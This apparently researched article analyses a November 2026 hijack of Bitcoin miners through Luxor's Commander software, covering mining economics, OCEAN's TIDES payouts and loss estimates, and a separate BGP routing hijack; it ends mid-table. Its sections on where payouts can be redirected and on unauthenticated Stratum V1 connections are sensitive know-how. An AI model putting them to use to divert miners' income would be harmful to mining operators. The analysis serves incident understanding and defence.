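# The November 2026 hijack of Bitcoin miners through Luxor's Commander software, and the warning of an AI "dark forest"

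## How Bitcoin miners earn money and who controls where their work goes

On 14 November 2026, attackers changed settings in Commander, a program that owners of Bitcoin mining machines use to monitor and configure them from one place. Customers' machines began working for a mining pool their owners had not chosen. Nick Hansen, chief executive of Luxor Technology, which makes Commander, blamed an AI-enabled attack and warned that businesses now live in an AI-powered "dark forest".

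### Hashes, blocks and pools

Bitcoin is a digital currency with no central bank. A network of computers keeps its record of payments and adds to it one batch, called a block, at a time. Mining is the competition to add the next block.

The competition uses a hash function, a calculation that turns any data into a number that looks random. Changing one digit of the input changes the output completely. A miner assembles a block header, an 80-byte summary of the proposed block, runs it through the function and checks whether the result falls below a target. If it doesn't, the miner alters the header slightly and tries again, since there is no shortcut. Custom chips, or ASICs, have dominated this work since 2013, according to Blockstream, a company that builds Bitcoin infrastructure. Hashrate is the number of guesses per second, measured in terahashes (TH/s, 10¹² guesses per second), petahashes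 (PH/s, 10¹⁵) and exahashes (EH/s, 10¹⁸).

The miner who finds a low enough number publishes the block and collects 3.125 new bitcoin plus the fees that users attached to their transactions. Fees are currently a small part of this income, adding 0.61% to the new coins between 14 and 27 November, according to BTC Mining Markets' *Bitcoin Difficulty +7.61% at Block 977,760* (2026).

Difficulty sets how low the target is. The network resets it every 2,016 blocks so that blocks keep arriving about every ten minutes, or 144 a day. The 2,016 blocks that ended on 27 November took 13.0 days instead of 14, so difficulty rose by 7.61%, to 145.09 trillion. Ten minutes is only an average. On 26 November the network went more than 98 minutes without a block, according to EconoTimes' *Bitcoin Mining Difficulty Rises 7.61% as Weak Fees Pressure Miners* (2026).

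The exact relation between work and reward is simple. Rosenfeld (2011), in *Analysis of Bitcoin Pooled Mining Reward Systems*, gives each hash a chance of 1 in 2³² × D of producing a block, where D is the difficulty. A miner making h hashes a second for t seconds therefore finds, on average,

expected blocks = h × t ÷ (2³² × D).

At the current difficulty a block takes about 6.2 × 10²³ hashes. To find one every ten minutes the whole network must run at about 1,038.6 EH/s, and this is how analysts usually infer the network's hashrate, which nobody can read off directly. With that figure in hand the formula becomes

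expected blocks per day = (miner's hashrate ÷ network hashrate) × 144.

The Antminer S21 XP, a mining machine made by the Chinese company Bitmain, runs at 270 TH/s, or about one part in 3.85 million of the network's hashrate. At that rate it would find an average of 0.0000374 blocks a day, or one every 73 years. Its average income from new coins is 0.000117 bitcoin a day, but an owner mining alone would earn nothing on almost every day. The chance of finding at least one block in a year is about 1.4%, and it does not rise with time, so after ten years without a block the expected wait is still 73 years. EconoTimes' *Independent Bitcoin Miners Find 41 Blocks So Far in 2026* (2026) counted 41 blocks found by solo miners up to 28 November, a period in which the network would normally produce nearly 48,000.

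Miners can make their income steadier by joining a pool, whose members work on the same blocks and divide the rewards. Rosenfeld shows that a member's average income stays the same, less the operator's fee, while its variance is multiplied by the member's share of the pool's hashrate. For the S21 XP mining alone, the standard deviation of a year's income is about 850% of the average. In a pool with 1% of the network's hashrate, which expects to find 1.44 blocks a day, it is about 4%.

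The pool still has to measure how much work each member did. It gives members a much easier target than the network's, and they send the pool each header that meets this target as a share, a proof of partial work. In a simplified example from Bitcoin Optech, a technical reference site for Bitcoin developers, 1% of hashes would make a valid block and 10% would make a share, so each share proves a tenth of the average work behind a block. Members cannot fake shares, because the only way to find them is to do the same hashing that finds blocks. A member who finds a winning header also cannot take the reward, because the header already commits to a particular payout transaction. Changing that transaction would change the hash, and the header would no longer meet the network's target.

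Pools pay for shares in different ways. Under pay-per-share, the operator pays a fixed amount for each share and bears the risk of going a long time without finding a block. Under pay-per-last-N-shares, the operator pays only when the pool finds a block and divides that block's reward among the most recent shares, so older shares can expire without earning anything. Hijacked machines pointed at a pay-per-share pool therefore earn money from the first share. OCEAN, the pool in the Luxor case, pays for a window of recent work, so hijacked machines there earn nothing unless the pool finds a block before their shares expire.

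Miners state all this in dollars as hashprice, the income they can expect from one unit of hashrate per day. Luxor coined the term in 2019, according to CoinLab's *Bitcoin hashprice explained* (2026), which gives the formula:

hashprice = (new coins + fees per block) × blocks per day ÷ network hashrate × bitcoin price.

In mid-November, with difficulty at 134.82 trillion and bitcoin near $64,000, miners earned about $30 per PH/s per day. By 30 November this had fallen to $25.70. On 6 December it was $19.04, a record low, according to Luxor index data cited in *Bitcoin Miners Face Record Pressure With Hashprice Below $20* (Belov, 2026). Difficulty did not change between 30 November and 6 December, so bitcoin's falling price caused nearly all of the drop between those dates.

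At $19.04, the S21 XP earns about $5.14 a day. It uses 87.48 kilowatt-hours, which cost $4.37 at five cents each, leaving the owner 77 cents before pool fees, repairs and the price of the machine. Belov also gives figures for an older model, the S19K Pro, which earns $2.28 a day but uses $3.31 of electricity, so its owner loses about a dollar a day. If a hijacker takes over the machines, the owner still pays for the power. The hijacker therefore gets the full $5.14 a day from the S21 XP and $2.28 from the S19K Pro, even though the older machine is unprofitable for its owner.

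### From the chip to the payout

A pooled machine connects to its pool, which sends it the material for a block header, including a transaction that directs the block's reward, usually to the pool itself. The machine builds the header and passes it to its chips along with the pool's target. The chips try variations of the header and return those that meet the target, which the machine sends to the pool as shares. The pool checks each share and credits it to an account. Occasionally a share also meets the network's target, and the pool then publishes the block, receives the reward and pays its members according to their shares. *Mining*, a chapter of Bitcoin's developer documentation, describes this process in full.

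Somebody decides who gets the credit at four points along this path:

1. The machine's own settings contain the network address of a pool and the name of an account there. Anyone who can edit those entries can choose who gets paid.
2. Fleet-management software writes the same settings on many machines at once. At a large site, hardly anyone sets up machines by hand, so in practice the decision sits here.
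3. The network connection carries the pool's instructions one way and the shares the other. Most pools have used a protocol named Stratum, and in the typical use of its first version, as Bitcoin Optech explains, pool members have no insight into what they are mining and no direct control over it. Somebody who can reroute or alter the traffic can put in a different destination without touching the machine, and attackers exploited this link in a separate hijacking the same month.
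4. The pool account determines where the money finally goes. An intruder who takes over the account can change its payout address while every machine continues to mine for the right pool under the right name.

None of these changes has to interrupt mining. The machine's chips receive a header and a target and return numbers. The payee appears only inside a transaction that the header condenses into a hash, so the chips do the same arithmetic whoever gets the money. A redirected S21 XP still draws 3,645 watts, gives off the same heat and shows 270 TH/s on its status page. Radar Digital's *Attack on Luxor diverts Bitcoin mining rewards* (2026) described the November attack as diverting rewards without interrupting mining.

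The evidence turns up at the pool. When someone has changed a machine's destination, the owner's usual account stops receiving shares, its recorded hashrate falls, and the next payout is smaller. An owner who checks only temperatures and power draw will miss all of it. Even one who does watch the account may put a dip down to something harmless, because miners switch machines off all the time. Harper, Dorey and colleagues (2026), in *Luxor Hashrate Lookback Series*, traced a fall in the whole network's hashrate in early June, from about 995 EH/s toward 894, partly to Texas miners cutting their use at times of peak electricity demand and partly to owners whose older machines no longer paid. The sign that distinguishes a hijack from an ordinary shutdown is a mismatch: machines that report full hashrate while the account they should be feeding shows little or none. (A stolen payout address leaves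 no such mismatch. There the shares arrive as usual and only the money goes missing.)

### Luxor's products and what Commander does

Luxor Technology Corporation sells services at several points on this path, and three of them are easy to confuse. Luxor Pool is a mining pool, which receives shares and pays for them. LuxOS is firmware, the basic software on a mining machine, and replaces what the manufacturer installed. Commander is fleet-management software, which sends instructions to machines. Customers can use it without LuxOS, since it also works with the standard firmware from Bitmain, MicroBT and Canaan. An intrusion into Commander is therefore different from a break-in at Luxor Pool or a flaw in LuxOS, although Luxor runs all three. Luxor also trades mining hardware and financial contracts on hashrate, sells energy services, and publishes market data under the name Hashrate Index.

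Luxor launched Commander on 1 April 2026 as "a single control layer" for a mining operation's entire fleet. In the announcement, Luxor (2026) said its "ecosystem" had over 500,000 machines. That figure covers all of its products, so it doesn't show how many machines Commander controlled. On its website, Luxor (2026) said it had over one gigawatt of mining and data-center computing under management. A gigawatt would run roughly 270,000 to 360,000 machines of the two models above, so the two figures probably count different things.

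A small program, which Luxor calls an agent, runs on a Linux computer at the mining site, on the same local network as the machines. It connects out to Luxor's cloud, sends data and carries out the commands it receives. According to Hashrate Index's *Introducing Commander*, operators can monitor each machine's hashrate, power use, temperature and errors. They can also send bulk commands to reboot hundreds or thousands of machines at once, put them to sleep, wake them, set a power target, install or update LuxOS, and change pool settings. The paid version offers all these features, while the free version only lets operators view the fleet and install or update LuxOS. A log records each command's type, user, time and outcome.

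Commander can also act without an operator. A function called Intelligent Miner compares hashprice with electricity prices every five minutes and sets a power level for each machine. It runs machines harder when power is cheap, slows them as the price climbs, and shuts them down when mining would lose money. Luxor reports a gain of 8 to 14% over simply switching machines on and off, based on its own tests using past prices in the Texas electricity market.

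This automation appeals to miners because margins can be as thin as 77 cents per machine per day, and no staff could retune 10,000 machines by hand every five minutes or move them all to a better-paying pool in an afternoon. But the command that moves a fleet to a better pool can also move it to a thief's account, and the software doesn't have to distinguish between the two. One EH/s, or about 3,700 S21 XPs, earns roughly $19,000 a day at the December hashprice. A thief could redirect all of those machines with one bulk command instead of reconfiguring each one separately.

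Some of Commander's features help with security, but only to a limited extent. The agent connects outward, so a site doesn't have to open its network to incoming connections, and strangers can't reach the agent directly. But commands from Luxor's cloud arrive over the connection the site has already allowed, so this doesn't stop an intruder who can issue commands there. The log helps operators work out what happened afterwards. Operators can also set a rule that automatically corrects pool settings when they drift from a chosen value. This is a good defence against tampering with a single machine, but an intruder who can edit the chosen value could use the rule to move machines to the wrong pool.

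The concentration also extends across companies, since those that share no premises, staff or network can still share a supplier whose failure can affect them all within the same hour. Smith (2026), in *64,000 Bitcoin Miners Redirected to OCEAN, but No Block Found*, viewed the November attack as exposing this weakness of centralized management, but noted that the attack's full scale remained unclear.

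## What happened at Luxor, and who said so

Press accounts say the redirection began at about 8 p.m. US Central time on Saturday 14 November, or 02:00 UTC on Sunday. The time appears in a Taiwanese article, 品傳媒's *6.4萬台比特幣礦機遭劫持 13 EH/s算力被導向OCEAN礦池、攻擊者未挖出區塊* (2026), which drew on two cryptocurrency outlets, MarsBit and Gokhshtein Media. CoinLab's *Luxor confirms Commander breach* (2026) gives about 9 p.m. Eastern, the same moment. Neither article attributes the time to Luxor.

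The first public warning came from CoreX Hosting, a company that houses and runs mining machines for their owners. CoreX said that someone had switched some machines to another pool without authorization. The attackers had also replaced the payout address with one of their own. OCEAN's dashboard showed the pool's total hashrate rising to nearly 50 EH/s, then falling back to about 40. One operator reported losing control of an entire site, and others said they had seen similar changes to their pool settings days earlier. Some operators said the attackers had probably got in through Commander, but at this stage they were guessing.

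On Sunday CoreX said the attack seemed to be over, with the diverted hashrate down from about 13 EH/s to about 100 PH/s. 品傳媒 had this news by 16:30 UTC, when it last updated its article, and was still waiting to see whether Luxor would respond. Luxor's confirmation was public by 19:49 UTC, nearly 18 hours after the attack's reported start. EconoTimes' *Luxor Confirms Commander Breach Affecting More Than 10 Customer Accounts* (2026) reported at that time the company's statement that hashrate had been misdirected through Commander.

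Nick Hansen's own posts seem to have come a little later. EconoTimes' *Luxor CEO Describes AI Role in Commander Hashrate Diversion* (2026), published at 22:03 UTC, reported that he had linked the diversion to AI and said Luxor would examine the incident and apologize to affected clients. The company also promised to compensate them for lost income.

On Monday 16 November the news site CoinDesk reported three payments, totalling about 0.243 bitcoin, to an address that CoreX had linked to the attack. This corrected Sunday's reports that the attackers had earned nothing. Luxor said that Commander was working normally again by then, and promised to publish a full technical report.

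### Luxor's account

Almost everything public about the incident comes from two companies. Luxor described the intrusion, and CoreX described its size. The table lists Luxor's main claims beside any evidence from other sources.

| Luxor's claim | Other evidence |
|---|---|
| Attackers changed customers' pool settings through Commander | Operators suspected Commander before Luxor confirmed it, but nobody has published technical evidence |
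| The changes affected just over a dozen customer accounts | None |
| Engineers patched Commander within two hours of detecting the changes | CoreX saw nearly all the diverted hashrate disappear by Sunday, which is consistent with this but doesn't date the patch |
| Nobody took data from Luxor's systems | None |
| Luxor Pool and LuxOS were untouched | Press accounts describe changed settings and no other tampering |
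| The attack was AI-enabled | None |
| Luxor will compensate customers in full | No confirmation of completed payments |

Luxor is in the best position to know most of these things because it runs the software and holds the records. It also has an interest in reassuring its customers. That doesn't make its claims false, but several of them still can't be checked independently.

The reported number of accounts varies slightly. On Sunday, EconoTimes and CoinLab reported more than ten. On Monday, Radar Digital reported just over a dozen, and Brooks (2026), in *Luxor*, reported more than a dozen. Luxor may have found a few more overnight, or the outlets may have paraphrased the same statement differently. The discrepancy hardly matters, because an account can control ten machines or ten thousand. If an account belongs to a hosting company, its machines may have many owners, so the number of people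 who lost income could be much larger than a dozen.

Luxor's claim that nobody took data is harder to assess. Luxor made it within 20 hours of the hijack's reported start, while Hansen was still promising to examine what had happened. Luxor has not explained whether it had checked its records and ruled out theft, or had just not yet found any sign of it. The claim, as Radar Digital relays it, covers a leak or extraction of data, which does not rule out that the attackers could view customers' settings and lists of machines while they had access. Luxor may well be right, since the attackers could make money without taking any data.

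The claim about LuxOS matters to owners because it affects how they repair their machines. If the attackers changed only the pool address and account name, owners can fix a machine by restoring those entries. If the attackers had altered the firmware, owners would also have to reinstall it on every affected machine before trusting that machine again. A breach of Luxor Pool could have exposed the balances and payout addresses of miners who had never used Commander. Nothing in the press accounts suggests that either happened, and Luxor's description of the damage fits what the operators reported.

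### Where the 64,000 machines come from

The most widely repeated figures, about 64,000 machines and 13 EH/s, come from CoreX. Luxor had not confirmed them when Radar Digital wrote on 16 November, and it doesn't appear to have confirmed or denied them since.

CoreX could see its own machines and OCEAN's public dashboard, but not other companies' Commander accounts, so its total was presumably an estimate. The press reports don't explain how CoreX arrived at it. It may have divided the extra hashrate at OCEAN by the output of a typical machine.

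The two figures imply an average of 203 TH/s per machine. This is plausible for a mixed fleet, since the older S19K Pro runs at about 120 TH/s and the newer S21 XP at 270. However, if CoreX calculated one figure from the other, their agreement adds no evidence for either.

OCEAN's dashboard showed the pool's hashrate falling by about 10 EH/s from its peak. This independent evidence makes a diversion of very roughly the reported size plausible. But the total doesn't separate hijacked machines from those of willing customers, who may have joined or left the pool on the same night. The press accounts also leave out OCEAN's hashrate just before the attack, which would help in judging the size of the diversion.

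CoreX's figures are compatible with Luxor's count of accounts, although they make the incident sound much larger. If 13 accounts held 64,000 machines, each would average about 4,900 machines and 1 EH/s. A fleet of that size, made up of either of the two models above, would draw roughly 14 to 18 megawatts, which is ordinary for an industrial mining site. All 64,000 machines would be about 13% of the 500,000 that Luxor counts across all its products, and would have supplied about 1.3% of the Bitcoin network's hashrate at the time.

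Some reports nevertheless presented CoreX's figures as though Luxor had confirmed them. CoinLab ran the headline "Luxor confirms Commander breach: 13 EH/s sent to OCEAN", and its summary included the 13 EH/s in what Luxor had confirmed. The article, however, calls the number an estimate. It also describes Commander's role as only suspected, which contradicts the headline and was out of date once Luxor had confirmed the breach.

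*64.000 mineros redirigidos, Luxor confirma la brecha en Commander* (Maldonado, 2026), published on 17 November, mentions both the 64,000 machines and Luxor's confirmation in its headline. The summary below it reports a diversion of up to 13 EH/s without a source. Luxor had admitted only to a breach affecting about a dozen accounts, but someone who read just the headlines and summaries would reasonably conclude that it had admitted to losing control of 64,000 machines.

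### The two-hour response

Luxor's two-hour figure covers the time from when it detected the changes to when it patched Commander. How long a customer's machines mined for someone else depends instead on when the attackers changed the settings and when the machines returned to the right pool.

The first gap is between the change and its detection. If Luxor noticed the redirection immediately, the patch was in place by about 10 p.m. Central on Saturday. If it took three hours to notice, the patch could have come as late as 1 a.m., and the company's statement would still be true. CoinLab reports that Luxor's internal monitoring flagged the redirection, and also that CoreX was the first to publicize it. Both can be true, because Luxor could have been working on the problem before saying so publicly. But the reports don't give a time for either the internal alert or CoreX's first warning, so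 it is unclear which came first.

Attackers may have already used the same weakness on a smaller scale against the operators who had seen similar changes days earlier. If so, the incident began well before Saturday, Luxor's monitoring missed the first part of it, and compensation for Saturday night alone would not cover some customers' full losses. Those operators might instead have had an unrelated problem. A stolen password or an employee's mistake can also change pool settings, and other attackers were diverting miners by a different method that same month. 品傳媒 does not identify the operators or say whether they used Commander.

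Patching Commander stops attackers from using the same route again, but it doesn't by itself change the settings they have already written to the machines. A redirected machine keeps working for the wrong account until someone corrects its settings. CoinLab and Radar Digital both report that Luxor's engineers patched the software and then began restoring the original settings, but neither says when they finished.

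By CoreX's figures, 100 PH/s was still being diverted when it called the attack over. At an average of 203 TH/s per machine, that would be about 500 machines, less than 1% of the original number, but their owners were still losing their income.

品傳媒 had published CoreX's update by 16:30 UTC on Sunday, so most of the diverted hashrate must have left within fourteen and a half hours of the reported start. The diversion may have been much shorter, perhaps little more than the two hours in Luxor's statement. Brooks describes the redirection as brief, which is consistent with a shorter duration, but gives no end time.

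### What was still missing in early December

Searches in early December 2026, three weeks after the attack, found no post-mortem from Luxor, no statement from OCEAN, and only one affected business, CoreX, that had commented under its own name.

A post-mortem could settle many of the open questions. If Commander's command log recorded the attackers' changes, Luxor should be able to publish when the first change was made, how many machines were involved and when it corrected the last machine, without helping another attacker. Describing the vulnerability is more delicate, but customers have good reason to want some account of it, because they currently have only Luxor's word that the patch works.

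OCEAN's share records could test the 13 EH/s figure without relying on Luxor or CoreX. They should show when work for the attackers' address arrived and how much there was. Affected customers' usual pools should also have records of when their hashrate disappeared and came back, but these would date the diversion only for those customers' machines.

Nobody has publicly identified the attackers. Investigators can start with the payments, but a Bitcoin address has no name attached, and Radar Digital notes that the payment records do not establish who controls this one. CoreX, not Luxor or the police, first linked the address to the attack. As of Monday morning, 16 November, the bitcoin was still there. If the attackers later send it to an exchange that checks its customers' identities, the exchange may be able to connect the address to a person.

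CoinLab reports that Luxor has promised to pay for the redirected hashrate as if it had mined normally, but some details are missing. For a customer of a pay-per-share pool, the amount is simple to calculate once the times are known. It is less simple for a customer whose pool pays only when it finds a block, because Luxor could pay either the average income for the missing hours or what the customer would have earned from the blocks the pool actually found. Over a few hours the two amounts could differ considerably, and the better method might vary by customer. If the account holder is a hosting company, the money may also have to pass through the host before reaching the machines' owners.

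As of 16 November, Luxor had not confirmed that it had finished paying compensation, and Brooks listed whether any had already gone out as an unanswered question. No confirmation had turned up by early December. But Luxor could have settled with a dozen customers privately, so the lack of an announcement is only weak evidence that it still owes them money.

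## How much was taken

CoinDesk traced 0.243 bitcoin to an address linked with the attack. Luxor's customers lost more, probably about 0.65 bitcoin, or $42,000, which is what their machines would have earned at their usual pools. The two amounts differ because OCEAN pays for work in instalments, and the number of instalments depends on luck. Neither amount can be calculated from the headline figure of 13 EH/s alone, because hashrate is a speed and nobody has published how long the machines ran for the wrong account.

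### How OCEAN pays for work

OCEAN divides its rewards by a rule called TIDES (Transparent Index of Distinct Extended Shares). *TIDES Technical Documentation* (Hughes, 2024) describes a log in which the pool records every valid share in the order it arrives. The pool weights each share by its difficulty, so the log is in effect a count of the hashes each member has done.

When any member finds a block, the pool starts at the newest share and counts backwards until it has covered eight times the network difficulty. That is the work it takes, on average, to find eight blocks. This stretch of the log is the window, and everyone with shares in it gets a proportional part of the reward:

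payment = block reward × (1 − pool fee) × member's work in the window ÷ (8 × D).

D is the difficulty, as before, and the member's work is hashrate × seconds ÷ 2³², which puts it in the same units.

A share earns again at each new block until newer work pushes it out of the window. On average it earns eight times, an eighth of its value each time. The eight payments add up to the average income that Rosenfeld's formula gives for any miner, less the fee. The number of payments varies, and if blocks arrive at random, a share has an e⁻⁸ (0.0335%) chance of leaving the window without earning anything. This agrees with the 99.9665% chance of at least one payment that Hughes gives.

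The long window makes a newcomer's first payments small. While the hijacked machines were mining for the pool, their 13 EH/s made up about a quarter of the nearly 50 EH/s it showed. After an hour, they would have filled only 1% of the window, so a block found then would have paid their account 1% of the reward.

Conversely, when a miner leaves, its shares stay in the log and keep earning. Hughes presents this as an advantage for miners who shut down for maintenance or to save power. It also helped attackers who had lost control of the hijacked machines.

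How long this lasts depends on the pool's hashrate, because the window is measured in work rather than hours. At 40 EH/s, roughly OCEAN's hashrate after the attack, the pool would find a block every four hours on average and fill the window in about 32 hours. MiningBoard, a site that compares mining pools, puts OCEAN's share of the network at 4.28%, or about six blocks a day, which is a similar pace.

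### Why finding no block did not mean earning nothing

On Sunday CoinLab reported that the attackers had mined no blocks and that their payout address had received nothing. The next morning Smith wrote, in an article labeled "No human review", that the address had received nothing because the attackers had mined no blocks. The article's social media text read, "no block was found, so the attackers got no direct Bitcoin reward."

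That would follow for someone mining alone, but not at OCEAN. If "no block was found" means that none of the hijacked machines found a block, their shares still earn part of any block a member finds. If it means that the whole pool had found nothing since the attack began, the attackers had earned nothing so far, but their shares were still in the window when the next block came.

An early report of an empty address could have been accurate. By the estimate below, the diverted work was only about a fifth of what it takes on average to find a block, so the hijacked machines had roughly an 81% chance of finding none. OCEAN as a whole, even at 50 EH/s, had about a 45% chance of going 2.6 hours without finding one.

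The claim was less likely to be accurate by the time CoinLab published it, at 21:44 UTC on Sunday. Almost 20 hours had passed since the reported start. OCEAN would find about five blocks in that time on average, and the chance of it finding none was below 1%. CoinLab drew on other outlets and was probably repeating news from earlier in the day.

If the hijacked machines found no blocks, the attackers' bitcoin came from blocks that other OCEAN members had found. Those members would each have received about 2.6% less from every block while the hijacked shares made up that much of the window. New members normally offset this by finding blocks of their own, which the others share in. Machines that leave after a few hours offset it only on average, and these may not have offset it at all.

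### What reached the address

Cointelegraph counted two payments totalling about 0.162 bitcoin. CoinDesk, citing Radar Digital, later counted three totalling about 0.243 bitcoin, or $15,700. The third payment was therefore about 0.081 bitcoin, the same as the average of the first two. TIDES should produce this pattern once the hijacked machines stop submitting shares, because the existing shares earn the same fraction of every block until the oldest drop out of the window.

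The amounts come from Bitcoin's public record of payments, so they are the most reliable figures in this case. The link between the address and the attack is less certain because it rests on CoreX's identification. The attackers may have entered other addresses in the settings on other customers' machines, in which case they received more than 0.243 bitcoin.

Even OCEAN may not know who controls the address. In an endorsement on OCEAN's website, a user praises the pool for asking for no identification, "only payout address".

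The bitcoin hadn't moved by Monday morning, but we can't conclude much from that. Bitcoin's rules prevent anyone from spending newly mined coins until the network has added another 100 blocks, which took about 15 and a half hours at November's pace. If OCEAN paid the address directly from the blocks it mined, as it usually does, whatever arrived after late Sunday was still locked when CoinDesk looked.

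Nobody appears to have published a later count, and there are no reports that OCEAN froze the account or withheld a payment. The price of bitcoin had dropped to $45,386 by 5 December, according to a transfer record from Whale Alert (2026), a service that tracks large cryptocurrency transactions. At that price the three payments were worth about $11,000, nearly a third less than when they arrived.

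### Working back to the hijack

The size of each payment makes it possible to run OCEAN's formula backwards and estimate how much work the attackers diverted. Neither Luxor nor the press has published such a calculation. The one here is an original estimate, and it makes several assumptions:

- Difficulty was 134.82 trillion throughout. It had just fallen to that level, by 9.13%.
- A block paid 3.144 bitcoin, made up of 3.125 new coins and the average fees for the second half of November.
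- OCEAN kept 1%, the fee that MiningBoard lists.
- Each of the three payments was for one block, and all the hijacked machines worked for the one address.
- The diverted hashrate was a steady 13 EH/s, which is CoreX's figure.

In an hour, 13 EH/s makes 4.68 × 10²² hashes. Dividing by 2³² gives 10.9 trillion units of difficulty. The window holds 8 × 134.82 trillion, or about 1,079 trillion, so each hour of hijacking filled 1.01% of it. One percent of 3.144 bitcoin, less OCEAN's fee, is about 0.0314 bitcoin per block.

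A payment of 0.081 bitcoin therefore corresponds to 2.6 hours of hijacking, or 2.6% of the window. In that time the machines would have made about 1.2 × 10²³ hashes.

| Duration at 13 EH/s | Payment from each OCEAN block | Customers' lost income |
|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 0.031 BTC | 0.25 BTC ($16,000) |
| 2 hours | 0.063 BTC | 0.51 BTC ($32,500) |
| 2.6 hours | 0.081 BTC | 0.65 BTC ($42,000) |
| 6 hours | 0.19 BTC | 1.5 BTC ($97,500) |
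| 14.5 hours | 0.46 BTC | 3.7 BTC ($236,000) |

An answer of 2.6 hours fits the rest of the story well. Luxor's two-hour response leaves about half an hour for the company to notice the problem and for the machines to go back to their own pools. (They wouldn't all have gone back at once, so 2.6 hours is better read as the equivalent of a full-strength hijack that lasted that long and then stopped dead.)

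The last row shows the longest diversion consistent with the press reports, since CoreX's news that the attack was over had appeared by then. A diversion of that length at the full 13 EH/s would have produced payments more than five times as large as those CoinDesk found. So either most of the machines went back to mining for their owners much sooner, or the hijacked machines never totaled 13 EH/s.

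The payments alone can't show how much hashrate was diverted or for how long. They fix only the product of the two, at about 33 EH/s-hours. A diversion of 5 EH/s for 6.7 hours would have earned the same as one of 16.7 EH/s for two hours. The other evidence is OCEAN's dashboard, which showed the pool's hashrate falling by about 10 EH/s from its peak. If that drop was the hijacked machines leaving, they had been there for a little over three hours.

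CoreX's figure is therefore plausible. The payments would look the same if the true number were 10 EH/s, but at 1 EH/s, earning them would have taken about 33 hours, longer than the time between the reported start and the early hours of Monday, US time. The payments provide no check on the count of 64,000 machines, because one new machine or two old ones could have produced the same shares.

### What customers lost

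The simplest way to calculate the loss is to multiply the diverted hashrate by hashprice and by the duration in days:

loss = 13,000 PH/s × $30 × hours ÷ 24.

That is $16,250 an hour, or about $42,000 over 2.6 hours. The $30 is the approximate hashprice in mid-November, equal to 0.000469 BTC per PH/s per day at November's difficulty and fees. This is close to the 0.000474 BTC that Harper and colleagues recorded at the end of June, when difficulty was slightly lower.

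The loss can also be calculated without CoreX's hashrate or a guess about the duration, and the answer is the same. Each OCEAN block pays for an eighth of the value of the work in the window. A payment of 0.081 bitcoin, plus the 1% that OCEAN kept, therefore implies work worth eight times as much, or 0.65 bitcoin. Diverting half the hashrate for twice as long would have caused the same loss, so the loss is a good deal more certain than the number of machines, although the calculation still assumes that there was only one address.

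The 0.243 bitcoin is a misleading measure of the harm. The attackers had received three instalments, or about three-eighths of what their victims had lost. If OCEAN had found two blocks in that time instead of three, the attackers would have received a third less, but the customers would have lost just as much. Radar Digital rightly warned that the payments are not a definitive calculation of the losses, and Luxor had given no total of its own.

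The loss averages about 66 cents for each of the 64,000 machines and around $3,200 for each of the 13 customer accounts, though one large hosting company could easily account for most of the total. Owners who mine at other pools would have paid a fee there, so their net loss was a percent or two lower.

The owners also kept paying for electricity. At five cents per kilowatt-hour, 64,000 machines of the two models described earlier would have used $23,000 to $30,000 worth in 2.6 hours. The owners would have bought the same power if the machines had been working for them, so this doesn't add to the $42,000 loss. But an owner whose margin is usually thin lost far more than the profit those hours would have brought, because most of the missing income was needed to pay for electricity.

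These sums are modest for Luxor, which has promised to cover the lost income. But a full day at 13 EH/s would have cost customers about $390,000, so quick detection affected the final bill far more than anything the attackers did with the proceeds.

The public statements don't specify whether Luxor will compensate customers in bitcoin or in dollars at the November price. The difference matters because the price has fallen. On 14 November 0.65 bitcoin was worth about $42,000, and by 5 December it was worth a little under $30,000. A customer who sells bitcoin as soon as it arrives, to pay for power, needs the November dollar value to be made whole, while one who would have kept the coins needs only the coins back.

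### Whether the payments had finished

A share leaves the window once enough new work has arrived, however many blocks the pool has found in the meantime. Shares are paid eight times on average, but a spell of bad luck is not made up later, so the attackers did not have five payments still to come after the first three.

On the assumptions above, with OCEAN running at 50 EH/s during the hijack and 40 EH/s afterwards, the first hijacked shares left the window at about 09:30 UTC on Monday 16 November, and the last of the main group left at about 12:45. A block found before 09:30 would have added another full payment of 0.081 bitcoin, or about $5,200, and one found between then and 12:45 would have added less.

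It is unclear whether CoinDesk counted before or after that, because "Monday morning" covers both. At nine in London, payments could still have arrived for almost four more hours. By nine in New York, any further payments would probably have come only from machines that had been slow to come back.

By chance, OCEAN would make three or fewer payments during a full passage through the window only about 4% of the time. That makes it somewhat more likely that CoinDesk looked early and missed a payment or two. OCEAN could also have stopped paying the account, since it calculates how to split each reward before anyone finds the block, but there is no evidence that it did.

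Small additions were likely in any case. When CoreX declared the attack over, about 100 PH/s was still going to the wrong account. If those machines continued for another 12 hours, they would have added about 0.003 bitcoin (about $190) to each payment, and their shares would have stayed in the window for up to a day after the main group's shares had left it. Hughes notes that pools may hold back amounts this small until they reach a minimum, so some of this bitcoin might never reach the address.

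Monday's total was probably not quite final, but it is unlikely to have grown much. A rise in difficulty lengthens OCEAN's window and can bring expired shares back into it, but the rise on 27 November came too late to help the attackers. It extended the window by about two and a half hours, and the hijacked shares were by then twelve days old.

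## The other hijacking of November 2026: false internet routes

Another attack hijacked Bitcoin miners in the same month as the Commander attack. Braiins, which runs a mining pool and makes firmware, reported in its *SECURITY ALERT* of 25 November 2026 that false routing information had been sending miners to an impostor pool. The attacker had taken control of the network path between the machines and the pool. Nobody had broken into the machines or into Braiins, and the machines' settings were correct throughout.

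### Why an impostor could pass for the pool

The internet is made up of tens of thousands of separate networks, which use the Border Gateway Protocol (BGP) to announce which addresses they can reach. Networks accept many of these announcements without verifying them, so a false one can divert traffic meant for one company's servers to somebody else's. This is called route hijacking.

A bank's website faces the same danger, but a customer's browser asks the site for a certificate, a signed proof of identity that an impostor can't produce. Without a valid certificate, the browser refuses to connect or at least shows a warning. Plain Stratum V1, the protocol most miners use to talk to their pools, has no such check. It sends everything unencrypted, and Braiins explains that miners have had no way to verify who is at the other end since the protocol appeared in 2012. Virus Bulletin's *$83k in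 bitcoins 'stolen' through BGP hijack* (2014) made the same point. The miner's username and password don't help, because they only tell the pool who the miner is.

The weakness is in the protocol, so it affects any pool that accepts plain V1 connections. Braiins says this exposes the "vast majority" of the world's hashrate.

### What Braiins recorded

In early November, miners began to report strange share difficulties. A pool sets the difficulty for each machine to determine how much work a share must prove. On three Antminer S19s in Brazil, the connection dropped and came back at the same address, and the difficulty then climbed to 536,870,912. Even the newer S21 XP would find a share that hard only about once every 2.4 hours, which is far too rarely for a pool to measure a single machine's work.

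Braiins checked 30 days of its own records and found that it had sent no miner such a value. It then looked for other miners that had vanished and returned in the same seconds as these three.

| Dates | Region | Episodes | Size of each | Length of each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7–12 November | Latin America, mostly Brazil and Argentina | 19 | 120–400 sites, 36–174 PH/s | 1.5 minutes to 3 hours |
| 16 November | Brazil | 1 | 3 machines in the recording | 3 minutes |
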